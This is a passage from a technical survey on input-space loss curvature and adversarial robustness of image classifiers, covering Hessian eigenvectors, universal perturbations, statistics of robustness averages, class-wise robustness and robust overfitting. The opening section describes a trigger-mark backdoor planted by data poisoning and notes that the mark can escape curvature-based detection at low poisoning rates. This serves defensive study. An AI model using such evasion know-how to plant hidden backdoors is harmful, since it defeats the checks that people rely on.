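*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, the 2026 paper on data poisoning, uses the mean Hessian. In one of its attacks, the attacker stamps a small L-shaped mark on some training images and labels them all as one target class. If the attack succeeds, the trained network assigns any image with the mark to that class. The mark is the same for every image, so the mean Hessian is the right matrix to examine. The paper's code averages the Hessian products over the dataset, finds the leading eigenvectors, and compares them with the mark.

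When the attacker poisoned enough of the data, the top eigenvector was recognisably a noisy picture of the mark. However, the attack usually started to work at lower poisoning rates. The paper explains this with a mathematical model in which the curvature that the mark adds grows with the square of the mark's effect on the network's output. A mark with half the effect adds only a quarter of the curvature, which the network's normal curvature can hide. In some nonlinear models, the mark can be fully effective and add almost no curvature.

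The mark also didn't always appear in the first eigenvector. In CIFAR-10 networks trained with a slope penalty, it overlapped most with the second eigenvector (0.94) when the attacker poisoned about 1% of the images, and with the first (0.95) at 2%. Someone who looked only at the first eigenvector would largely have missed the mark at 1%. A visible pattern is therefore good evidence of a strong backdoor, but not seeing one is only weak evidence that the network has no backdoor.

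### The averaged curvature profile

In their 2018 study of adversarial training, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the curvature profile at each of 100 random test images and averaged the profiles. They measured ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of street-view photos of house numbers, before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took 20 passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN. Its adversarial examples came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. They fine-tuned trained networks instead of starting from scratch so that they could attribute any change in curvature to the adversarial examples.

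On both datasets, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and the curvature fell sharply after fine-tuning. Most directions were nearly flat even in the original networks, which helps explain why random noise rarely fools those networks.

An averaged profile keeps the sizes of the eigenvalues but discards the corresponding directions. For the Hessians diag(10, 0) and diag(0, 10), the averaged profile is (10, 0), while the eigenvalues of the mean Hessian are 5 and 5. So a profile with a few large values means that a typical image has a few sharply curved directions, which could differ between images.

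The same fine-tuning raised the gradient's average overlap with the top eigenvector from 0.43 to 0.90. The squared overlap is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the top eigenvector. This share averaged at least 18% before fine-tuning and at least 81% after it.

The loss function may explain part of the rise. In a two-class network with linear logits, all the curvature comes from cross-entropy and lies along the gradient, so the overlap is exactly 1. Fine-tuning that makes the logits more linear should move the network closer to this case.

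Better alignment also tightens the theorem's bounds on the smallest harmful change. If slope, margin and curvature are all 1, the upper bound is 43% above the lower bound at an overlap of 0.43, but only 6% above it at 0.90. These overlap values are also averages, however. An average of 0.43 could come from 1,000 images that are all near 0.43, or from a set where about half are near 0.9 and the rest near zero. In the second case, the bounds would be tight for half the images and very loose for the others.

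### Directions that many inputs share

Attacks that use one change for all images provide the clearest evidence that images share their sharply curved directions. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single changes that fool a network on most images. Their algorithm starts with no change and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current change fails to fool the network on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that would push that image across the decision boundary, then shrinks the total if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats this until the total change fools the network on enough of the images.

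"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports tests of six networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Adding the same perturbation to every image altered the predicted label of 77.8% to 93.7% of images, depending on the network. The perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The algorithm computed it from 10,000 training images, without using any validation images. Even with 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the algorithm produced a perturbation that altered more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

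If each image had its own unrelated weak directions, no small change could do this. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, traced the effect to curvature, though of the decision boundary instead of the loss. A boundary is positively curved in a direction if it bends towards the image, so that a sideways move crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary. Suppose the smallest harmful change has length 1 at every image, and the boundary has a curvature of at least $\kappa$ along nearly all directions in some $m$-dimensional subspace that the images share. Their theorem then states that a single change of length at most

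$$\rho = \frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}$$

fools the classifier on a share of about $1-\delta$ of all images. With $\kappa = 0.25$, $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this length is 2.98. One change about three times as long as the smallest fitted change would therefore fool the classifier on about 90% of images. If the boundary were flat, a random change to a CIFAR-10 image would typically need a length of about 55.

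To find such a subspace, they took 100 training images and moved each to the nearest point on the decision boundary. At each point they computed the Hessian of the difference between the two classes' logits, restricted to directions along the boundary, and then averaged these Hessians. The leading eigenvectors of the average spanned the subspace. They then drew random vectors from it and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which random noise changes the network's label for most images. For a small CIFAR-10 network, these vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images.

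This result is strong because the subspace was computed from 100 images and worked on images outside that set. A control experiment also supports the role of curvature: random vectors reached lower rates when they came from a subspace built from the directions perpendicular to the boundary, ignoring curvature. The paper concludes that curvature is the governing factor in robustness to universal perturbations. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it didn't test whether lowering a network's curvature weakens the attack.

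Retraining against a few universal perturbations gives limited protection because the shared subspace contains many other directions that an attacker can use. In the 2016 experiments, five more passes of training with ten such perturbations reduced one network's fooling rate only from 93.7% to 76.2%, measured with a newly computed perturbation.

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) studied how these directions affect classification without an adversarial attack. For each class, they moved images from other classes to the boundary with that class and took the eigenvectors of the mean Hessian there. Adding or subtracting the most positively curved direction moved images into the class, negatively curved directions moved images out of it, and flat directions had almost no effect. For example, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes made one network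 classify a deer, and most other images, as a frog.

The paper explains in an appendix that averaging the Hessians makes sense only if the main directions of curvature are largely the same across images. These directions are specific to one point on the boundary, and nothing guarantees that those at another point are similar. The paper's plots support the assumption for the networks studied, because the class score followed nearly the same curve from image to image and mostly just shifted up or down.

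In their 2017 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested making classifiers robust by suppressing the shared curved directions. Jetley and colleagues objected that networks need these directions to recognise the classes. When they projected images onto a few of the most curved directions, the networks often still classified many of them correctly. The flattest directions were far less useful for classification.

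They also tested how discarding information affects accuracy and robustness. Shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. Adversarial changes made for the full-size images then altered only 41.65% of labels instead of all of them, but making those changes ten times larger raised the rate to 88.30%. The test is indirect because shrinking a photograph removes fine detail in general and doesn't target the curved directions. It still shows that a defence can reduce accuracy and leave most images vulnerable to larger changes.

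### Why a mean can mislead

Even with the right order of operations, a mean can rank two networks incorrectly for a given attacker. Suppose networks A and B both classify every unaltered image correctly. Network A has an adversarial distance of 1 at every image. Network B has a distance of 2 at 90% of images and 0.1 at the other 10%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean adversarial distance | 1 | 1.81 |
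| Median | 1 | 2 |
| 5th percentile | 1 | 0.1 |
| Robust accuracy at budget 0.5 | 100% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy at budget 1.5 | 0% | 90% |

Model B has the larger mean and median, but at a budget of 0.5 it fails on 10% of images, while model A fails on none. Only the low percentile shows this weak group. At a budget of 1.5, B is the better model.

If you plot robust accuracy against every possible budget, the area under the curve equals the mean adversarial distance. The mean therefore also includes robustness at budgets larger than any attacker would use, and almost half of model B's mean comes from budgets between 1 and 2.

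Randomised smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This gives a certified radius within which the answer can't change, and researchers often compare such defences by their average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right about every cat, and no change to the image can alter its answer.

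Sun and colleagues also found that existing training methods raised the average radius while consistently making networks less robust on hard images. As a demonstration, they trained a network with methods that included discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones, and it reached the highest average radius reported for CIFAR-10. They recommend replacing the average with a distribution over images, and they use the distribution of the network's accuracy on noisy copies of each image.

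Means also depend on the mixture of images in the test set. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that a set with too many easy or hard images can make a comparison between two classifiers very weak. If the share of hard images for model B rose from 10% to 60%, its mean distance would fall from 1.81 to 0.86, below that of model A, without any change to either model. (A sample can also have the wrong mixture by chance.)

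A few images with extreme curvature usually pull the mean up. If 99 images have a top eigenvalue of 1 and one has 1,000, the mean is about 11, which is far from the value for any image. A training method that flattened the surface around only that one image would cut the mean from about 11 to about 1 without changing the other 99.

The average adversarial distance has to be computed from each image's own curvature, because putting the mean curvature into the formula can give a much smaller value. When the slope is negligible, the distance is roughly $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, where $c$ is the margin and $\nu$ is the curvature. Suppose the margin is 0.5 for all of 100 images, and the curvature is 1 for 99 of them and 1000 for the last. The distance is then 1 for the 99 images and 0.03 for the last one, so the average distance is 0.99. The mean curvature is about 11, which gives a distance of only 0.30.

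Averaging ratios can also give a different result from dividing averages. For the low-curvature network of Srinivas and colleagues, the average Hessian norm divided by the average slope is 1,144 / 22.0, or 52. They report normalised curvature as the average of the ratios at individual images, which is 70.

### Reporting the distribution

The simplest remedy is to plot the whole distribution, with the curvature or distance on one axis and the share of images below that value on the other. Plotting two networks together shows whether one is better everywhere or only for part of the dataset. Large curvature values may need a logarithmic axis.

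When there is room only for numbers, the median describes a typical image and one or two quantiles describe the most vulnerable ones. These are high quantiles for curvature, such as the 90th and 99th percentiles, and low ones for adversarial distance, such as the 10th and 1st. The mean can stay in the table for comparison with older papers. Jetley and colleagues plotted the median class score with a band from the 30th to the 70th percentile, which suited their claim that most images behave alike. That band is too narrow for a claim about robustness because it leaves out the most vulnerable 30% of images.

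These quantiles are more reliable than the worst value in the dataset, which a single mislabelled or unusual picture can determine. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* notes that a picture close to the border between two classes should be easier to push across it, so equal adversarial distances for all images aren't necessarily desirable. The pictures in the tail are therefore worth inspecting. If they are ambiguous even to people, the network may be behaving reasonably, but if they are clear pictures of cats and ships, the network has a real weakness that the mean didn't show.

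## How many inputs, and which, a claim about the dataset needs

A result from 100 test images supports a claim about the whole dataset only if the images are a random sample, and even then it has a sampling error. This error is easy to calculate for robust accuracy. It is usually much larger for average curvature, because a few images can dominate the average.

### Robust accuracy from a random sample

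Suppose the true robust accuracy is $p$ and a tester attacks $n$ randomly drawn images. The measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and about 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard deviations of $p$. Halving this margin takes four times as many images.

The formula fails when the network survives every attack, because it then gives a margin of zero. An exact calculation works better here. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance that all $n$ images survive is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence,

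$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Images | 95% margin when robust accuracy is near 50% | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 31 points | 26% |
| 100 | 10 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.03% |

If only one image is tested and it survives an attack, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, so it provides almost no evidence about the other images.

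Attacking all 10,000 images in a test set leaves no sampling error for that test set, but the result still has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point for future images. That margin doesn't account for harmful changes that the attack failed to find, or for variation between training runs.

Comparing two networks takes fewer images if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose network A is robust on 52% of 1,000 images and network B on 50%. If each network had its own random sample, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.4 points. With shared images, only those on which exactly one network is robust add to the error. If only A is robust on 6% of the images and only B on 4%, the margin falls to just under 2 points.

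### Why average curvature needs more images

A single image can change the accuracy on $n$ images by at most $1/n$, because a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, but curvature has no such limit. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, plotted the curvature at every training image in several standard datasets and found that most images had low values and a few had very high ones.

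As a fraction of the mean, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the ratio of standard deviation to mean, divided by $\sqrt n$. In the earlier example, 99% of images had a top eigenvalue of 1 and the rest had 1,000, so the mean was about 11 and the standard deviation about 99. If the dataset is large, estimating that mean with a 10% margin requires roughly 31,000 images. Estimating an accuracy near 50% with the same relative margin requires about 384.

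Some curvature distributions have even heavier tails. If the share of images with curvature above $t$ falls in proportion to $t^{-1.5}$, the standard deviation is infinite, and the error of the mean shrinks only with the cube root of $n$. Halving the error then takes eight times as many images, instead of the four times needed when the standard deviation is finite.

Researchers also have to divide computing time between images and random vectors. Suppose a researcher has enough time for 10,000 Hessian-vector products to estimate the mean squared Frobenius norm, and the standard deviation across images is three times the mean. In the worst case, where one eigenvalue dominates each Hessian, using 100 images with 100 vectors each gives a standard error of about 30% of the mean. Using 10,000 images with one vector each reduces it to about 5%, because the noise from the vectors averages out across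 images. But the values for individual images are then too noisy for percentiles, so a plot of the distribution needs more vectors per image.

### Bootstrapping the mean

The bootstrap estimates the sampling error from the measured values themselves, without assuming a particular distribution:

1. Measure the curvature at each of the $n$ images once.
2. Draw $n$ of these values at random, allowing repeats, and average them.
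3. Repeat the second step 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 averages as a 95% interval.

This requires computing no further gradients. To compare two networks, researchers should draw images instead of values, use the same images for both networks in each draw, and record the difference between the two means each time.

The bootstrap can't add extreme values that the sample missed. In the dataset where 1% of images have a curvature of 1,000, a sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every bootstrap average is then 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, although the true mean is 11. A useful check is how much of the sample's total curvature comes from its top 1% of images. If that share is large, the interval is unreliable, and a larger sample could change the mean a great deal. A small share doesn't rule out the problem, since the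 sample may have missed the extreme values.

The median is much more stable, but high percentiles again need many images. With 1,000 images, only about ten lie above the 99th percentile, and with 100 images there is a 37% chance that none does.

### Robustness differs by class

The choice of images also matters, because some classes are much easier to attack than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD with a budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 67% for automobiles and 17% for cats, although the training set had the same number of images of each. Networks with ordinary training had much smaller differences in clean accuracy between classes, and PGD fooled them on almost every image.

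Xu and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model of two classes. Each class is a cloud of points, and one cloud is more spread out, which makes it harder to classify. The best robust classifier behaves as if both clouds were closer together by the size of the attack, which moves the boundary towards the harder class. With the values in their two-dimensional illustration, making the best linear classifier robust raises its error on clean points from about 1.1% to 1.5% for the harder class and lowers it from 0.8% to 0.5% for the easier one. The model shows that adversarial training can widen a gap between classes, but the effect is far smaller than in CIFAR-10.

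The pattern seems to come mostly from the data. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how far each class's accuracy was above or below a network's average, then compared these differences across architectures. The cosine similarity between any two architectures was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet, and changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule made little difference. They suggest that networks do badly on cats and dogs because the two look alike. These comparisons used clean accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that the same is true of robustness.

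More recent results show the same weak classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of them and "dog" in the other four. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), "cat" and "deer" were the most vulnerable classes under a 100-step PGD attack.

Newer training methods have narrowed but not closed the gap between average and worst-class robust accuracy. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. With standard adversarial training, a network had an average robust accuracy of 46.4% but only 16.8% on its worst class. The paper's method, which adjusts the confidence of the training labels for each class, raised these figures to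 50.3% and 31.0%.

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust networks have larger gaps between classes, but this depends on how one measures the gap. They use the difference between the best and worst class scores, which can't be large when all the scores are near zero. Their tables also include a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average. It tends to be lower in networks with higher scores: about 0.14 for several of the strongest and above 0.3 for two of the weak ones.

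If cats made up half the test set instead of a tenth, the average robust accuracy of Xu and colleagues' network would fall from about 44% to 32% without any change to the network. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) avoids the same problem for curvature over weights by measuring the same images before and after fine-tuning. Using the same images for input curvature would likewise separate a change in the network from a change in the sample.

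### What stratified sampling gains

Stratified sampling fixes the number of images from each class in advance, so the sample can't contain too many cats by chance. The gain follows from splitting the variance into two parts. Let $p_k$ be the robust accuracy for class $k$ and $\bar p$ the average over equally common classes. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K p_k(1-p_k) + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K (p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

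The left side, divided by $n$, is the variance of the measured accuracy in a simple random sample. Taking $n/K$ images from each class removes the last term, the variance between classes.

For the standard adversarially trained network in the soft-label paper, the class accuracies have a standard deviation of 17.9 points around the average of 46.4%. Differences between classes therefore account for 0.032 of the total variance of 0.249, so stratifying by class cuts the variance by about 13%. With 1,000 images, this reduces the margin of error from 3.1 to 2.9 points, as adding about 150 images would. Stratifying needs no extra images, but the gain is small because most of the variation is between images of the same class. For the network trained with the paper's own method, stratifying cuts the variance by only about 7%.

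The gains can be much larger for curvature if a quick measurement, such as a single gradient difference, identifies the images likely to have high values. Suppose it splits the dataset into a group with 90% of the images, where curvature has a standard deviation of 1, and a group with the other 10%, where it is 30. Sampling $n$ images in proportion to group size gives the estimated mean a variance of $(0.9\times1 + 0.1\times900)/n$, or $90.9/n$. The best allocation samples each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, so 77% of the sample comes from the small group. The variance is then $(0.9\times1 + 0.1\times30)^2/n$, or $15.2/n$, so the same precision takes about a sixth as many images. The final average has to weight the groups by their true sizes because the small group is overrepresented in the sample.

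A claim about the worst class needs enough images of that class. With 100 cat images and a robust accuracy of 17%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The lowest of ten measured class accuracies also tends to be too low, because a class is more likely to come out worst when its sample happens to be harder than usual. Measuring that class again on a fresh sample corrects this.

### Which images have high curvature

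Curvature also varies within a class, partly for reasons that have little to do with attacks. In *Samples with Low Loss Curvature Improve Data Efficiency* (2023), Garg and Roy measured how much the gradient changed along its own sign direction at each CIFAR-10 training image. The distribution had a sharp peak near zero and a broad hump at higher values. When Garg and Roy summed the values from six architectures, more than 2,000 of the 50,000 images stayed in the low peak. These images were mostly clear, typical examples, while high-curvature images had confusing backgrounds or unusual angles, such as a truck seen from behind.

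A random sample of a few dozen images may contain very few unusual ones, and a hand-picked set of clear pictures will make the network look less curved than it is. Confident predictions may account for part of the peak at low curvature.

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy linked high curvature to memorisation, in which a network learns the label of one training image without learning a pattern that applies to others. They deliberately overfitted their networks, estimated the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian at each training image and averaged each image's estimates over all passes through the data. They then compared these averages with existing memorisation scores, which measure how much the prediction for an image changes when it is left out of training. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet.

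Garg and colleagues call this a high match because the lists have at least 50,000 entries. This reasoning is weak, because two unrelated lists of mostly positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity however long they are. The experiments with wrong labels are better evidence. When 1% of labels were wrong, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher curvature than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one almost every time on MNIST, 97.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on CIFAR-100. Among the 60 CIFAR-100 training images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to pairs of duplicate pictures with conflicting labels.

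A few labelling errors can raise the mean curvature of a training set considerably. For a mislabelled image, the loss measures how far the network's output is from a wrong label, so its curvature isn't evidence of how easily an attacker could cause a mistake. Researchers can report the mean with and without the images they find to be mislabelled, provided they remove the same images for every network. Test images behave differently during training, so these findings about training images don't transfer to them directly.

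The link also has some theoretical support. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) derives bounds that connect input curvature to memorisation and to differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one training example can affect the model.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied networks that generate images. Curvature averaged over a set of images was a good indicator of how much the model had memorised overall, but the curvature at one image didn't predict how often the model would copy that image.

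### Estimates with a stated error

GF-Score is one of several methods that estimate robustness over a whole distribution and state an error. It gives each image a score equal to $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, about 1.25, times the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, or zero if the network is wrong. Shah and colleagues average this score within each class. Because it always lies between 0 and 1.25, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. With $n_k$ images of class $k$ and $K$ classes, all the class averages are within

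$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi\log(2K/\delta)}{4n_k}}$$

of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten classes with 1,000 images each, this is 0.069 at 95% confidence. The same approach doesn't work for raw curvature, which has no known upper limit.

The guarantee for the gap between the best and worst classes is twice as wide, at 0.137. Three of the 17 networks have a measured gap smaller than this, so the bound doesn't rule out that all their classes are equally robust. For ImageNet, which has 50 validation images in each of its 1,000 classes, the formula gives 0.41 for each class, about a third of the scale.

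Shah and colleagues also describe the score as a certified lower bound on the adversarial distance, but it can't be one for classifiers in general. For the earlier linear classifier, with the input at distance 1 from the boundary, the score is 0.58 at a logit scale of 1 but 1.25 at a scale of 10, which is more than the true distance. The stated error therefore covers only how well the sample represents the average score, not whether the score measures robustness.

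Other methods estimate how often random changes cause an error. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) estimates this probability even when it is tiny. It uses multilevel splitting, which finds random changes that shrink the margin a little, searches near those for changes that shrink it further, and multiplies the success rates of the stages. Eight stages, each with a success rate of one in ten, give a probability of one in 100 million.

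*Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2021) instead tests whether the failure rate is below a chosen threshold, with a chosen limit on the chance of a wrong verdict. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the sampling from one input to a whole class.

These guarantees concern random changes, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and an image at distance 1 from the boundary. An attacker can change the label with a move of length just over 1. A random change of length 10 has a typical component of only $10/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.18, towards the boundary, so it changes the label less than once in 60 million tries. A tester who draws a million such changes will almost certainly see no failures. The tester can then correctly state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below three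 in a million, even though the image is easy to attack.

Attacking each image in a random sample tests robustness directly, but it gives only a lower limit on the failure rate. Each successful attack proves that the network fails on that image, so the lower limit is statistically valid. There is no matching upper limit because the attack may have missed adversarial examples. An upper limit requires a robustness certificate for each sampled image. If all of 100 randomly drawn images have one, then with 95% confidence at least 97% of images from the same source are robust within the certified budget.

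### How a weight-space surface settles as data are added

Research on dataset size and loss surfaces also asks how many examples are enough, but for the surface over weights. Kiselev, Meshkov and Grabovoy (2026), in *Robust Convergence of Loss Landscapes through Distributional Averaging*, and Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, study how much the average training loss changes near a trained solution when one more example joins the dataset. If $\mathcal L_k(w)$ is the average loss over $k$ examples at weights $w$, then

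$$\mathcal L_{k+1}(w) - \mathcal L_k(w) = \frac{\ell_{k+1}(w) - \mathcal L_k(w)}{k+1},$$

where $\ell_{k+1}$ is the loss on the new example. Both papers square this change and average it over weights near the solution. They prove that the result shrinks at least as fast as $1/k^2$, if the losses and their derivatives stay within fixed limits.

Kiselev and colleagues present this as a way to judge whether a dataset is large enough. However, the average can be inaccurate even if one more example barely changes it. If the loss at fixed weights has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, adding one example to a set of 100 typically changes the average by about 0.01, but the average is typically still 0.1 away from its true value.

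Kiselev and Grabovoy tested their version on a language model with 107 million weights. For small changes, moving the weights only along the most curved directions, fewer than one in a million, gave nearly the same result as moving them in every direction. The curved directions may not explain this match, because for very small changes both results depend mostly on the change in loss at the solution itself, which is the same whichever directions one chooses.

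With input curvature, adding an image changes the average over the dataset but not the surfaces around the other images. The running average can still mislead in the same way. After 200 images with a curvature of 1, it looks settled, but a single image with a curvature of 1,000 would raise it to about 6.

### How many images benchmarks use

Researchers commonly measure robust accuracy on the whole test set when the images are small. Shah and colleagues used the standard sets of 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet. Their method needs only one pass through the network per image, while attacks take far longer. The five RobustBench accuracies they list for ImageNet are all multiples of 0.02 points, which is consistent with testing on 5,000 images. If so, the top accuracy of 38.14% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

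Even 10,000 images don't justify every ranking. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks have robust accuracies of 78.79% and 78.80%, a difference of one image.

Studies of input curvature have used fewer images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 for their curvature profiles, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* used 1,000. These numbers may be enough to detect a tenfold difference between networks, but a few unusual images could easily produce a difference of 20%. To judge this, readers need a bootstrap interval or something similar along with the mean.

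## Whether robustness on training inputs carries over to unseen inputs

A network's measured curvature can be more than ten times lower on training images than on new images. Robust accuracy shows a similar gap. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images.

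### Why training images look flatter

Training makes the network more confident about the training images, and because cross-entropy flattens out at high confidence, the slope and curvature of the loss both shrink around them. Adversarial training also flattens the loss surface around these images more directly, by lowering the loss at attacked versions of them. Both effects extend to new images only as far as the network generalises.

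Srinivas and colleagues compared training and test images for four versions of ResNet-18. The table shows the difference between the test and training averages, divided by the training average.

| Network | Slope | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.75 | 12.28 | 0.025 |
| Slope penalty | 11.33 | 11.22 | 0.017 |
| Low curvature | 19.99 | 11.33 | 0.129 |
| Low curvature and slope penalty | 21.82 | 10.43 | 0.146 |

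The paper's formula divides the difference between the training and test values by the test value. That can't be right, because the result could never exceed 1 when the test value is larger, and the reported differences in slope and Hessian norm do. According to the caption, the test norms are more than ten times the training norms, which implies division by the training value. On this reading, the standard network's average slope was 12.75 times as large on test images as on training images, and its Hessian norm was 13.28 times as large. Its normalised curvature differed by only 2.5%, and the largest difference for any network was 14.6%. The formula takes absolute values, so the direction of these small differences is unknown.

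A gap this large can reverse a comparison between networks. The standard CIFAR-100 network had an average Hessian norm of 6,062 on test images. If the same ratio applies to it, its average on training images would be about 456. An adversarially trained network in the same paper averaged 501 on test images, so someone who compared that figure with the standard network's training figure would wrongly conclude that the standard network was less curved.

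Srinivas and colleagues leave the cause of the gap to future work, but the earlier formulas for a two-class network with linear logits suggest an explanation. With $p$ the probability of the correct class and $a$ the slope of the logit difference, the loss has slope $(1-p)a$ and curvature $p(1-p)a^2$. If $p$ is 0.99 at a training image and 0.87 at a test image, the slope of the loss is 13 times larger at the test image and the curvature about 11 times larger, but the normalised curvature, $pa$, is only 12% smaller. The logit difference has the same slope at both images, so these changes come only from the network's lower confidence at the test image.

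A stable normalised curvature is therefore not evidence that robustness carries over. In the example, the test image is less than half as far from the decision boundary as the training image, yet their normalised curvatures are nearly the same. Normalised curvature is good for comparing the shape of the surface on the two sets, but it detects overfitting poorly.

Dividing one average by the other would again be misleading. For the network with both treatments, it would give a normalised curvature half as large on test images as on training images, but the average of the ratios at individual images changed by only 14.6%.

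The comparison includes no adversarially trained network. For those, most of the evidence about training and test images comes from attacks.

### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, further training kept improving robustness on training images while robustness on test images fell. The paper called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets tested. In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on test images tends to keep improving or hold steady, so people often train for as long as they can. The table shows robust accuracies under PGD, converted from the paper's error rates.

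| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Highest during training | End of training | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Maximum | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | Euclidean | 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean | 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
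| ImageNet | Maximum | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

Rice and colleagues trained public ImageNet networks further. The networks' final accuracy in the maximum norm is an average over the last five passes, with a spread of about 9 points, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on unseen inputs began to fall shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. When the learning rate was lowered more smoothly, accuracy also changed more smoothly, but the networks still overfitted and their best robust accuracy was lower. Wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end of training, but their robust accuracy still fell between the two.

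The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from its most robust training pass. This gave plain PGD training a robust accuracy of 57.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust accuracy, on the same architecture and attack. Much of the progress credited to newer training methods could therefore have come from the choice of when to stop training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

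Choosing the best pass by looking at the test images gives an optimistic result, because the same images are then used both to make the choice and to check it. To measure this bias, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to choose the stopping point. The chosen pass got 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the pass that did best on the test images. The bias was small in this case and easy to avoid.

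No other remedy tested beat early stopping when used alone. Training to the end with cutout, which masks a patch of each image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 50.9%. Combining early stopping with unlabelled images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

Later experiments have found settings in which the decline almost disappears. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image distortions. Robust accuracy was 46.0% at the end of training and 46.5% with early stopping. With plain adversarial training, it was 37.2% and 45.4%, respectively. These accuracies are lower than those of Rice and colleagues partly because Stutz and colleagues used AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD alone.

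They also found that the adversarial loss (the loss on attacked images) overfits more severely than the error rate. On test images it rose to about 4, compared with 2.3 for a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability. Most of the excess came from images that the network very confidently misclassified even without an attack. A rising loss can therefore mean that the network's confidence in its wrong predictions is increasing, even if it makes few new errors.

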